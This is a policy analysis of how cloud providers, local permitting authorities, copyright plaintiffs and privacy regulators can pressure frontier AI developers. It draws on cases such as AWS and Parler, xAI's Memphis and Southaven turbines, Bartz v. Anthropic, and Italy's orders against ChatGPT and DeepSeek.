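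Verifying means comparing a customer's statements with what its hardware is doing. A developer might say it is training several small models when it is training a large one that it should have reported. As enforcers, providers would slow, limit or end service to a developer that broke the rules. Banks already do similar work for governments when they identify customers and question suspicious payments, and far fewer companies can host a frontier model than can open a bank account.

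In most of the paper's examples, the cloud provider helps to enforce a government's rules. The provider might refuse to start a large training run until the developer proves it has notified the authorities. But Heim and colleagues also suggest that providers could write safety requirements into their own terms of service and enforce them without any new law. That would give a private company direct leverage over how developers test and release models.

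A provider can easily close a customer's account, but in 2024 it had to look at the customer's code to shut off one dangerous model and leave the others running. A developer could also split its work between providers so that each saw only part of it. For this reason, Heim and colleagues call for common reporting standards. They also want the rules to cover developers that own their data centres, but a company that is both provider and developer would then be reporting on itself. Foreign customers might leave American clouds if only American providers made these checks.

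### The know-your-customer rule

The US government came close to giving providers some of these duties. On 29 January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule based on President Trump's January 2021 executive order on malicious cyber activity and President Biden's order on AI. American cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers, make sure that foreign resellers did the same, and report certain large AI training runs, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The department could also have blocked customers it suspected of malicious cyber activity, or set conditions on their use of the cloud, according to another law firm, Wilson Sonsini.

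The proposal covered only foreign customers, so it would not have required providers to check on OpenAI or Anthropic. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend it to American customers who use frontier-scale computing power.

The department took comments until 29 April 2024, and there is no sign that it has issued a final rule or formally withdrawn the proposal. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, in a database of AI policy, still listed it as unfinished, based on a March 2025 copy of the text. By then Trump had revoked Biden's order, but not his own order. In mid-2025, National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* concluded that once the Diffusion Rule was gone, no American export control would restrict renting out computing power. The November 2026 rule on remote access has closed part of that gap.

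### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military surveillance agency, Unit 8200, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The Guardian had investigated with two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, according to Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025), a Reuters story. Microsoft announced a review on 15 August, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that it had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. He cited Microsoft's standard terms of service, which prohibit customers from using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

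Microsoft reached this decision without opening the customer's files. Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers had read the company's own financial statements, internal documents and messages. They found evidence that supported parts of the story, including details of the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. Smith thanked The Guardian because some of its sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments. Microsoft could partly confirm the story from its own records, but it might never have checked them if journalists had not reported it. Microsoft employees had also been protesting, and The New Arab reported that a dozen had been fired or arrested.

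Microsoft's cutoff came fifty days after the article, but Unit 8200 had apparently moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of publication, according to a later Guardian report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented. If the sources were right, the surveillance continued after Microsoft ended its own part in it.

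### Amazon and Parler

Amazon acted much faster against Parler, a social network that was popular with American conservatives and preferred to remove as few posts as possible. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, had hosted it since 2018. In November 2020, members of the public began complaining to AWS about violent posts on Parler, according to AWS's *Response to Congress Letter re Parler Suspension* (2021). Over several weeks, AWS sent Parler 98 examples of posts that encouraged violence. Parler removed some of them, but not always quickly.

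On 6 January 2021, supporters of President Trump stormed the US Capitol. Three days later, Amazon Web Services (AWS) told the social network Parler that it would suspend Parler's service the next day. Parler had offered to use volunteers to find violent posts, but AWS did not believe the volunteers could keep up. Parler later admitted to a backlog of 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence. The site went offline on the night of 10 January.

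Parler sued, arguing that its contract gave it 30 days to correct a breach. In *Parler LLC v. Amazon Web Services Inc* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington pointed to the next clause, which let AWS end the agreement "immediately upon notice" if it had the right to suspend service. AWS had that right whenever a customer was in breach, and Parler did not deny that some posts broke AWS's acceptable use policy. On 21 January the judge refused to order AWS to restore the service, though she did not finally decide Parler's claims.

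Parler's chief executive, John Matze, had expected the site to be offline for up to a week, BuzzFeed News reported, but its return took five weeks. By 19 January the site had partly reappeared with help from DDoS-Guard, a Russian-owned company, according to Fortune (2021). The Los Angeles Times (2021) reported its return on 15 February, although some users still had trouble reaching it. *Parler Is Back Online, Running On Cloud Hosting Provider SkySilk* (Turton, 2021) identified the new host as a small Los Angeles company whose chief executive said it did not condone hate but supported "the right to private judgment".

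AWS had made a fairly specific request, for an effective way of finding and removing violent posts, and had given Parler weeks of warning. It still lost Parler as a customer, and with it any further say over how Parler moderated posts. The loss cost AWS very little, since Parler was paying a little over $300,000 a month, or about $3.6 million a year, when AWS's annual revenue was about $45 billion.

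Such cutoffs are rare. AWS told Congress that it had millions of customers and that in 2020 it acted against about 75 accounts over prohibited content, not counting spam, malware and phishing. It said its ordinary abuse team had handled Parler, but an unnamed person told TechCentral that AWS's chief executive was always involved in decisions to drop customers like Parler. A decision to drop a frontier developer would surely involve someone at least as senior.

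### Which clouds the developers use

Anthropic's cloud contracts are unusually well documented because it filed a prospectus in October 2026. Kahn reported that the company has promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, including at least $389.9 billion from Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, SpaceX and Microsoft. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives separate figures for Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft from an earlier draft of the prospectus. Subtracting these from the $389.9 billion leaves about $138 billion for SpaceX.

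| Provider | Anthropic's commitment | Stake in Anthropic | Its own models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | about $138 billion | none known | Grok |
| Google | $111 billion | yes | Gemini |
| Amazon | $110 billion | yes | Nova |
| Microsoft | $31 billion | agreed in 2025 to invest up to $5 billion | MAI |
| Nscale and Lambda | up to $86 billion | none known | none at the frontier |

Parler would have needed about 30,000 years to pay AWS as much as Anthropic has promised it.

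OpenAI also spreads its work across several clouds. In October 2025 Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. A few days later OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. It also rents from Oracle and CoreWeave. These figures are a year old and have probably grown.

The other large American developers depend less on outside clouds. Google DeepMind and xAI run on data centres owned by their parent companies, Google and SpaceX. The managers who could shut off that computing power also run the developer, so outsiders have no separate cloud provider to work through. Meta has mostly built its own data centres, though in 2025 it agreed to rent more computing power from Google and CoreWeave.

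Anthropic could survive the loss of any one provider, but the timing would matter. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that all of the SpaceX capacity could be gone by the end of May 2027, because notice on the second of the two supply agreements can be given from March. At full delivery, the two agreements are worth about $3.1 billion a month. Much of the capacity that might replace them will come later. Anthropic has $213.8 billion of commitments that either side may be able to end or that depend on a partner's financing, buildings or permits, and it expects only $4.3 billion of that by the end of September 2027.

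SpaceX's threat to withdraw would therefore be strongest in the first half of 2027. Anthropic has the money to look elsewhere, with about $131 billion on hand according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), but it might not find enough chips.

### Investors and rivals

If Amazon stopped serving Anthropic, it would lose Anthropic's computing payments, the value of its Anthropic shares, and the revenue its cloud business earns from selling access to Claude. Zinner (2026) points out in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that companies Anthropic pays for computing are also among its shareholders and lenders. Lenders have a further reason to keep Anthropic in business, because they want their loans repaid.

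Cloud providers' shares don't give them much say over safety either. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners", presumably including the cloud companies. A company belonging to the founders will have 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote, and a separate trust generally chooses a majority of the board. A cloud company with non-voting shares can't use a vote to demand better testing, and it has a financial reason to protect Anthropic's income.

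People would suspect Google, like SpaceX, of trying to weaken a rival, because some customers who lost Claude would switch to Gemini. Parler made a similar accusation in court, claiming that AWS had conspired to help Twitter. The judge found no evidence of an agreement and noted that AWS did not yet host Twitter's main service. Anthropic could more easily show that Google had something to gain, since Google owns the competing product.

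Providers would have more leverage if they acted together, as the garment brands did, but American antitrust law makes that risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which Parler invoked, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint boycott by companies that compete with the developer would invite a lawsuit. AWS told Congress that it had not discussed Parler with Apple or Google, which had removed the app from their stores the same weekend. Congress could solve this problem by requiring every provider to refuse developers that had not met a safety standard, though the government would then be making the demand instead of the providers.

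### Safety terms in cloud contracts

The terms that Microsoft and Amazon enforced governed how customers used the service. AWS's acceptable use policy, as the court quoted it, bans activities that "may be harmful to others". That might cover a model already helping criminals, but it is a poor basis for telling a developer which tests to run before release. Frontier developers negotiate their own contracts, and most of the details are confidential. The terms in Anthropic's filing that have attracted attention concern minimum payments, delivery and notice periods. Musk's condition on the Colossus lease is the best-known attempt to add a safety term, but it may exist only in his posts.

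A more useful clause could require the developer to show a certificate from an outside evaluator before offering a new model to many users. The provider can probably detect when large-scale use begins, so it would know when to ask for the certificate. It could leave the tests to the evaluator, as nuclear exporters leave inspection to the IAEA. Anthropic might not object much. On Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic is willing to let outside evaluators work inside the company regardless of what rivals do, but is not willing to slow down alone.

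A provider would need to choose the penalty carefully, because closing Anthropic's whole account over one missing certificate would disrupt thousands of businesses. Heim and colleagues mention milder options, such as a fine or a cut in capacity. Anthropic could also avoid the clause by running the new model on another cloud whose contract didn't include it. Like the memory makers, a provider has its best chance to ask for such a clause before it signs a contract, and Parekh's figures include up to $150 billion of computing deals that Anthropic was still negotiating in October 2026.

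## Electricity and building permits

A cloud company needs a building and electricity before it can rent out chips. Both require permission from public authorities, many of them local, whose members answer to nearby residents. The best-documented dispute of this kind is over the gas turbines that xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, installed for its Colossus data centres around Memphis. Residents have sued xAI and regulators have threatened fines, but only over pollution, noise and missing permits.

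### Who can refuse a data centre

Rules vary by location, but a large American data centre usually needs most of these approvals, and its owner often asks for tax relief as well.

| Approval | Who usually decides | Typical reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Electric utility, under a state commission | Too little capacity |
| Air permit for generators | State or county agency | Emissions above legal limits |
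| Water and stormwater permits | State agency or water utility | Polluted runoff, scarce water |
| Zoning | City or county council | Noise, traffic, unsuitable land |
| Tax relief | Legislature or development agency | Poor value for taxpayers |

Most of these bodies can refuse only for reasons the law allows. MPB, Mississippi's public broadcaster, reported that federal air rules oblige regulators to approve a project that meets pollution standards, even if nearby residents oppose it. An official who denied an air permit because a developer had skipped a safety test would probably lose in court. Councils have more freedom over zoning, but they still need a reason related to land use.

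Tax relief is more promising because no company has a right to it. A state could offer an exemption only to data centres whose main tenant publishes independent safety tests. But the company could ask a neighbouring state for the same exemption without the tests.

A developer can avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating its own electricity. Gas turbines on trailers can be running within weeks. But they emit nitrogen oxides, which cause smog, so a developer that no longer needs the utility's consent may need an air permit instead.

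### Thirty-five turbines in Memphis

xAI announced Colossus 1 in June 2024 and began installing gas turbines there soon afterwards. In August the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), which represents local groups, asked the county health department for the turbines' permits and learned that there were none. SELC's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI* is one side's account, but it dates each step. xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025. In April SELC photographed 35 from the air. When the mayor said that only 15 were running, SELC took thermal images, which showed more than 30 in operation.

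On 17 June 2025 SELC gave xAI 60 days' notice of a lawsuit on behalf of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. xAI then removed all the turbines that had no permit, about a year after it started installing them. The county approved the other 15 on 2 July.

The threat of a lawsuit may not have been the only reason xAI gave up turbines. In May the Greater Memphis Chamber, a business group, had said that Colossus 1 had a new grid connection and that some turbines would be removed over the next two months. xAI lost much less by giving up turbines once it had grid power to replace them.

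### Across the state line

SELC appealed the county's permit on 16 July 2025. The same day, an xAI affiliate, MZX Tech, bought a former power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from the site of Colossus 2. That month, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI it could run turbines there without a permit. The regulator considered the turbines "mobile" because they sat on trailers, and "temporary" because each would stay for less than twelve months.

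The first turbines arrived in August. By April 2026 there were at least 27, able to generate 495 megawatts, according to the NAACP's complaint. Scientific American put the plant's capacity at about 1,775 megawatts by July, roughly six times the power of Colossus 1.

The Environmental Protection Agency rejected the exemption on 9 January 2026, stating that even portable turbines need permits, according to SELC's timeline. Five days later xAI applied to install 41 permanent turbines. Hundreds of people attended a hearing in February, and nobody spoke in the company's favour. The state permit board still approved the application unanimously on 10 March, 55 days after xAI submitted it. The permit requires pollution controls and emissions modelling, according to the Mississippi Free Press.

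The NAACP sued in April under the Clean Air Act, which lets private citizens take polluters to court when regulators do not. The Justice Department intervened for xAI in June, arguing that the data centre was vital to military operations (Stan, 2026, *xAI's polluting turbines are 'vital' to war, DOJ argues*). On 19 October the court rejected the department's attempt to end the case. A press release from Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP, quotes the judge's finding that no "fairly possible" reading of the Act gave the government that power (*Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court*, 2026).

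Eleven days later the judge, Debra Brown, denied xAI's request to dismiss the case. She accepted that the state had "fairly notified" xAI of its view, but held that the turbines were not mobile sources under federal rules, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. The ruling let the case continue but did not order xAI to switch anything off. Mississippi's regulator replied that it was not a party to the case and the order did not bind it. After a two-day hearing in November, the permit board upheld its approval of the 41 permanent turbines, as Ireland (2026) reported in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*.

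The temporary turbines, which eventually numbered 69, are due to be removed gradually. News From The States' *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* describes a 30 July state order that lets 13 of them run past the original twelve-month limit. The company told the Memphis Flyer that the permanent plant would replace all 69 by July 2027. By then, Southaven will have had temporary turbines for almost two years.

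### What the plaintiffs and regulators wanted

The NAACP asked the court to declare that xAI had broken the law, stop the unpermitted turbines, order better pollution controls and impose penalties, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*. Southaven residents filed a separate suit over noise, and the state accused xAI of starting construction without stormwater permits. None of these complaints concerned how xAI tested Grok or what safeguards it had. xAI applied for its Southaven permit in the same month that some governments blocked Grok over the images it generated, but air regulators had no authority to consider that.

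The penalties are also small compared with the project. The NAACP seeks up to $124,426 a day for each violation. A single violation lasting a year would cost at most

365 × $124,426 ≈ $45 million.

If the court counted each of the 27 turbines in the complaint separately, the maximum penalty would be about $1.2 billion. The company expects the stormwater case to cost at most $6.1 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges* (2026). That is 0.03 per cent of the $20 billion it plans to spend on its Southaven data centre. A developer racing its rivals might pay any of these sums to start a few months earlier, but an order to shut down the turbines would be harder to absorb.

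The NAACP's legal challenge advanced as far as it did because Congress had already written a standard for air pollution, set daily penalties and given private citizens the right to sue. A thermal camera was enough to show that turbines were running. No federal law gives citizens a similar right to sue over a developer's safety testing, and outsiders can't judge whether that testing is adequate from images of a facility.

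### A federal moratorium with a safety condition

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a plan to stop the building of AI data centres nationwide until Congress regulated AI. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would halt construction and upgrades at any site that develops or runs AI models at scale. It would also cover other sites above 20 megawatts with the dense racks or liquid cooling that AI chips typically use. Work could resume only after Congress had expressly ended the moratorium and passed laws to ensure that:

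1. The federal government will "review and approve artificial intelligence products before those products are released", to make sure that they are "safe and effective" and do not threaten workers' well-being, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
2. Workers benefit from AI, through policies that prevent job losses and share the companies' wealth.
3. New data centres do not raise consumers' electricity bills or harm the environment, affected communities can reject them, governments do not subsidise them, and they create union jobs.

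The first condition is a fairly specific demand about model safety, but only Congress can meet it. A developer that submitted every model to outside testing still could not build. The moratorium would give all developers a reason to lobby for a review law, since they could not expand without one. They would also have to accept the provisions on jobs, wealth and unions, which many would probably fight harder than the safety review.

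Existing data centres could keep running during the moratorium, so developers could still train and release models without federal review. They might be able to replace old chips with new ones, because the bill does not define "upgrading". A Congress with enough votes to pass the moratorium could require the review without first stopping construction.

The bill would make it harder for developers to build abroad instead, because it would ban exports of chips and other computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, have such laws, so an American developer could not easily move its next project to the Gulf.

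The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee on the day Sanders introduced it. PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), an Associated Press story, described it as unlikely to advance in either chamber. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine Democratic co-sponsors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Neither chamber appears to have voted on it.

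The bill's two sponsors emphasised different dangers. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, called for a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity", whereas Ocasio-Cortez's June statement began with government surveillance and sexual deepfakes. Combining these causes attracts more supporters but makes the bill's requirements harder to meet.

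### State and local moratoria

At least twelve states and several municipalities had proposals to pause data-centre construction by March 2026, according to *Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez Introduce Federal AI Data Center Moratorium Bill*. Many of these were only bills, but local opposition has affected a lot of construction. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks this opposition, estimated that opponents blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects between late March and June 2025, most of it delayed rather than stopped. That figure is well over a year old, and both construction and opposition have grown since.

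State and local campaigns are mostly about electricity bills, water, noise and farmland. No well-known state or local moratorium depends on how developers test or release their models, so the Sanders bill is unusual in calling for a safety review.

Developers can answer the usual complaints about data centres without changing their models. E&E News reported that Gwynne Shotwell, the president of SpaceX, promised President Trump that xAI would develop 1.2 gigawatts of its own power for Colossus 2 and do the same for every additional data centre. That may protect other customers from higher bills, but it also leaves the utility with less electricity to withhold as leverage.

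### How long it takes to build elsewhere

A data centre needs several approvals, which gives its opponents several chances to stop it. Suppose that a project needs five approvals and has an 80 per cent chance of getting each. Its chance of getting all five is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

So two projects in three fail. But a developer can apply in many places. If it tries ten sites and the decisions are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

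1 − 0.67¹⁰ ≈ 0.98.

Local decisions won't be fully independent, because voters in one county read about the fight in another, and a national backlash could close many sites at once. Even so, local authorities can stop a particular building far more easily than they can stop an AI developer.

Moving to another site still takes time. In Southaven, xAI had 495 megawatts of turbines within nine months of buying the old power plant, and 1,775 megawatts after about a year. It saved time by starting without a permit. If it had applied on the day it bought the site and waited the same 55 days for approval, it could have begun installing turbines in September instead of August.

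Mississippi, however, was unusually welcoming. Governor Tate Reeves called the Southaven data centre a "record-shattering $20 billion investment" in his office's announcement, and later sided with xAI in the NAACP's lawsuit. A developer that still had to find land, a gas supply and a friendly government would take longer.

Suppose a developer is refused a site that would have provided a fifth of its computing power, and a replacement takes six months longer. The developer works at 80 per cent of its planned capacity for half a year. That would put it at a disadvantage if its rivals were building on schedule, so it might agree to an outside safety test to avoid the delay. It would be less likely to agree to any condition that would itself delay its releases by six months.

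### Should local authorities try?

Supporters of local refusal can point out that a data centre needs approval from many separate authorities, so a developer cannot win by lobbying Washington alone. Nearby residents also care enough to attend hearings. Hundreds went to those in Memphis and Southaven, far more than would attend a consultation on model testing. Their lawsuit survived opposition from the Justice Department, the governor and one of the world's richest men.

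The main objection is that a county health department or zoning board has no expertise in AI safety. It could ask for an outside evaluator's certificate, as a cloud provider could, but it would still need legal authority to demand one. The building might also run hundreds of models over its lifetime, including some not yet designed when the board or department approved the site, so a permit condition would have to cover future models and carry penalties that still applied after construction.

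Residents might also drop such a condition in return for something they wanted more. Mississippi Today reported in October 2026 that xAI's parent company, facing lawsuits, had offered to buy homes near its Southaven sites. A family that sells and moves away from the noise has less reason to keep fighting, and the company can satisfy that family without changing how it tests Grok.

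## Training data and personal data

Outsiders can do little to withhold training data from a developer, because useful text comes from millions of sources and is easy to copy. They have more power after training, when authors can sue over copied books and privacy authorities can investigate the use of personal details. A court or authority can make a developer pay, delete files or stop serving a country. In 2023 Italy's privacy authority got OpenAI to ask ChatGPT users their age by making it stop serving Italy.

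### Why withholding data has little effect

Developers rarely depend on one source. DeepSeek told the Italian Competition Authority (2025) that it trains its models on several datasets that anyone can find online. A single author can withhold very little. The largest copyright settlement with an AI developer covers 482,460 books, so each book is about 0.0002 per cent of that total.

A publisher can refuse to sell a developer a licence, but the developer can buy printed copies instead. Anthropic bought books in bulk, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages, and a federal judge found this lawful in June 2025. Data that paid workers write or label is harder to copy, but developers can change suppliers. When Meta agreed to buy 49 per cent of the labelling firm Scale AI in June 2025, OpenAI wound down its work with Scale and used other firms.

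Data owners have a stronger position after training, because the developer cannot undo its copying and its own records may prove what it took. A class action also lets the owners of hundreds of thousands of books sue together, so it no longer matters that each book is a tiny part of the training data.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in San Francisco in 2024. Anthropic had downloaded books from Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, two collections of pirated books.

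In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was "fair use", a kind of unlicensed copying that US law permits. But he also found that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Anthropic could therefore keep training on books it had bought, but faced a trial over the pirated ones.

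In July Alsup allowed the authors to sue on behalf of a class of copyright owners, which made the trial far more dangerous for Anthropic. Damages for ordinary infringement normally start at $750 per work, and a jury can award up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For the works in the eventual settlement, the range was

482,460 × $750 ≈ $362 million

to

482,460 × $150,000 ≈ $72 billion.

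The upper figure was more than five times the $13 billion that Anthropic raised in September 2025. The authors also risked losing at trial or on appeal, and the two sides agreed on terms in August 2025.

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over when Alsup retired, gave final approval to the Anthropic copyright settlement on 20 July 2026. Her *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) puts the total at $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work before costs and fees. By 16 April, owners had claimed 91.3 per cent of the works. Silicon Canals reported that Anthropic is paying in four instalments, starting with $300 million in October 2025 and ending in September 2027. No date had been set for the first payments to authors when the Authors Guild published *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright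 Settlement* (2026).

Anthropic must also destroy the files it downloaded from the two pirate collections and any copies of those files, except those the law requires it to keep. Anthropic stated that it had not used either collection to train any commercially released model. If that is right, destroying the files does not change Claude. The authors gave up their claims over past copying, but they can still sue over Claude's outputs and over anything Anthropic did on or after 25 August 2025.

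### What the authors could demand

Copyright law entitles an author to payment, an order against further infringement and the destruction of infringing copies. It gives the author no say in whether a model helps criminals or how the developer tests it. Some class members asked for new licensing schemes, credit for sources in Claude's answers, an end to training on scanned books and, in one case, deletion of Anthropic's models. Martínez-Olguín ruled that these requests went beyond the settlement and the remedies available under it. None of the requests she described was for safety testing.

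In a settlement, the two sides can agree to terms that a court could not order. The authors' lawyers could in theory have given up some of the money in exchange for an outside audit of Claude. But they represented copyright owners, who would have received less money in return for something unrelated to their loss, and the judge had to find the settlement fair to those owners.

The $1.5 billion settlement is a weaker deterrent than it was. It is little more than 1 per cent of the $131 billion that Anthropic had on hand by October 2026. A developer can also avoid a similar settlement by buying the books it trains on.

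Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) describes the case as one of dozens brought by copyright owners. The settlement sets no precedent for the others, and courts have disagreed. Two days after Alsup's ruling, another San Francisco judge ruled for Meta in a similar case, largely because the authors offered too little evidence that its models harmed the market for their books. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German music-rights society. The court held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine songs, that storing them in a model counted as copying, and that OpenAI owed damages.

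### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Privacy authorities can act faster than courts. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' personal data. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data and had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, according to La Voce di New York's *ChatGPT bloccato in Italia* (2023). In a later decision, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the Garante recalled that ChatGPT also gave false information about people and had no age check, although OpenAI meant it only for users over 13.

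ChatGPT cannot answer without processing what its users type, so OpenAI withdrew it from Italy on 31 March. OpenAI offered to meet the Garante on 3 April, and its top managers joined a video call two days later. On 11 April the authority set out nine measures in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023).

| Deadline in 2023 | What OpenAI had to do |
|---|---|
| 30 April | Explain how it trains on personal data, and show users the notice |
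| 30 April | Let people object to this use, and correct or erase false details about themselves |
| 30 April | Stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data |
| 30 April | Ask all users in Italy their age when the service returned |
| 15 May | Run an information campaign in the Italian media |
| 31 May | Submit a plan for verifying ages, to start by 30 September |

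The Garante promised to suspend its ban once OpenAI met the April requirements. ChatGPT became available in Italy again on 28 April, after 28 days. OpenAI had made its privacy policy easier to find and added a form that let people in the EU opt out of having their data used for training, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*.

Most of these changes concerned privacy, but the age check was meant to protect children from harm, so the Garante did change one of OpenAI's safety practices. No public chip licence is known to have done that for any developer. The check was weak at first because it relied on the age that users typed in. The Garante got it quickly because the demand was specific, anyone could verify the change by opening the website, and OpenAI wanted to return to Italy.

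### The fine and the Irish office

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month publicity campaign about its use of data, partly because, in the Garante's view, OpenAI had never run the information campaign due in May 2023. ChatGPT was already back online by that deadline, so the Garante could no longer offer to lift the suspension in exchange for compliance, though it could have banned the service again.

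The Court of Rome (2026) annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 because the Garante no longer had jurisdiction. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a single base in the EU generally answers to the authority of the country where it is based for processing that affects people in several countries. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, and the Irish authority recognised it as OpenAI's EU base on 15 February 2024. The Garante had opened its case a few weeks before this recognition and argued that it could still punish violations completed before then. The judge disagreed and held that the Garante should have passed the unfinished case to the Irish authority.

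The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law, as ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) points out. It is unclear whether the Garante appealed. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the fine as the only final decision any European privacy authority had made about ChatGPT's launch.

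The one-stop shop gives other national authorities less power over a developer that has an EU base. They can still impose urgent measures, but only for up to three months. The Irish authority now matters more, and it has stopped some training without issuing a fine. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause plans to train on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices, an easier way to object and filters on its models' answers. In August 2024 the authority took X to the Irish High Court for using Europeans' posts to train Grok, and within weeks X agreed to stop using them permanently. Both companies could still train models on other data.

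### DeepSeek's refusal

The Garante questioned DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, soon after the company's app became popular worldwide. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it. The law covers any company that offers services to people in the EU, wherever it is based, and Italians could still use DeepSeek's website.

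The Garante rejected the reply and on 30 January ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) lists the violations, including having a privacy policy only in English, having no EU representative and storing users' data in China without the safeguards EU law requires. Unlike the order of 11 April 2023, it sets out no measures that would end the ban.

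Despite the ban, the chatbot was still usable in Italy on 10 December 2025, when officials from the country's competition authority were using it. Sources disagree about the chatbot's legal status. The Cross-Border Data Forum described the ban as continuing in March 2026, whereas ECC-Net Italia's *Antitrust launches investigation into DeepSeek over lack of disclosure on hallucinations* reported that DeepSeek had returned after making commitments on data protection.

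Germany had no more success. In May 2025 the Berlin Data Protection Commissioner (2025) asked DeepSeek to stop unlawfully sending users' data to China or remove its apps from German stores. DeepSeek did neither, so the commissioner reported the apps to Apple and Google as illegal content. According to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*, Google said it did not intend to remove the app, which was still available in August.

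### Why OpenAI complied and DeepSeek did not

OpenAI had more to lose in Italy. It had been selling ChatGPT subscriptions since February 2023 and had created its Irish subsidiary six days before the ban, so it evidently meant to do business in Europe. Authorities in Spain, France and Germany were also starting to investigate, and defying Italy might have led to OpenAI losing access to other countries too. The Garante's demands were modest by comparison, since OpenAI could meet the April deadline with notices, online forms and an age question, without retraining a model.

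DeepSeek's chatbot was free and the company did not advertise it in Italy, so losing Italian users cost it little revenue. Because DeepSeek had no offices outside China, the Garante would have had little to seize if it had imposed a fine. Keeping Europeans' data out of China would also have required new servers and staff abroad, a much larger change than adding a form.

The competition authority was more successful with the same company. In April 2025 it opened a case against DeepSeek for not warning users clearly enough about hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as fact. That December it accepted DeepSeek's commitments. These included permanent warnings in Italian and translated terms of use, which the authority called the site's first adaptation for any country. DeepSeek had added the warnings by April 2026, according to the Italian Competition Authority (2026).

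DeepSeek also promised to reduce hallucinations by filtering its training data more carefully, training its models further on specialised questions and drawing on current sources. This promise concerns how a developer builds its models more directly than anything the Garante obtained. But the authority's account includes no target error rate, so it would be hard to prove that DeepSeek had broken the promise.

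DeepSeek accepted Italian demands that it could meet with a translation and some engineering it already wanted to do, but resisted one that would have changed where it kept its data. This suggests that it did not oppose Italian regulation as such.

### Ordering a developer to delete a model

A company that has to delete unlawfully collected data can still profit from the model it trained on that data. To prevent this, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, sometimes requires the company to delete the model as well. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement.

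In a settlement announced in January 2021, the FTC required Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app, to delete any face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. Everalbum had combined millions of faces from those photos with public images to train its face-recognition technology. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about when it applied face recognition to their photos, and had broken a promise to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts. The settlement also required Everalbum to delete the closed accounts' photos and the facial data it had extracted without consent.

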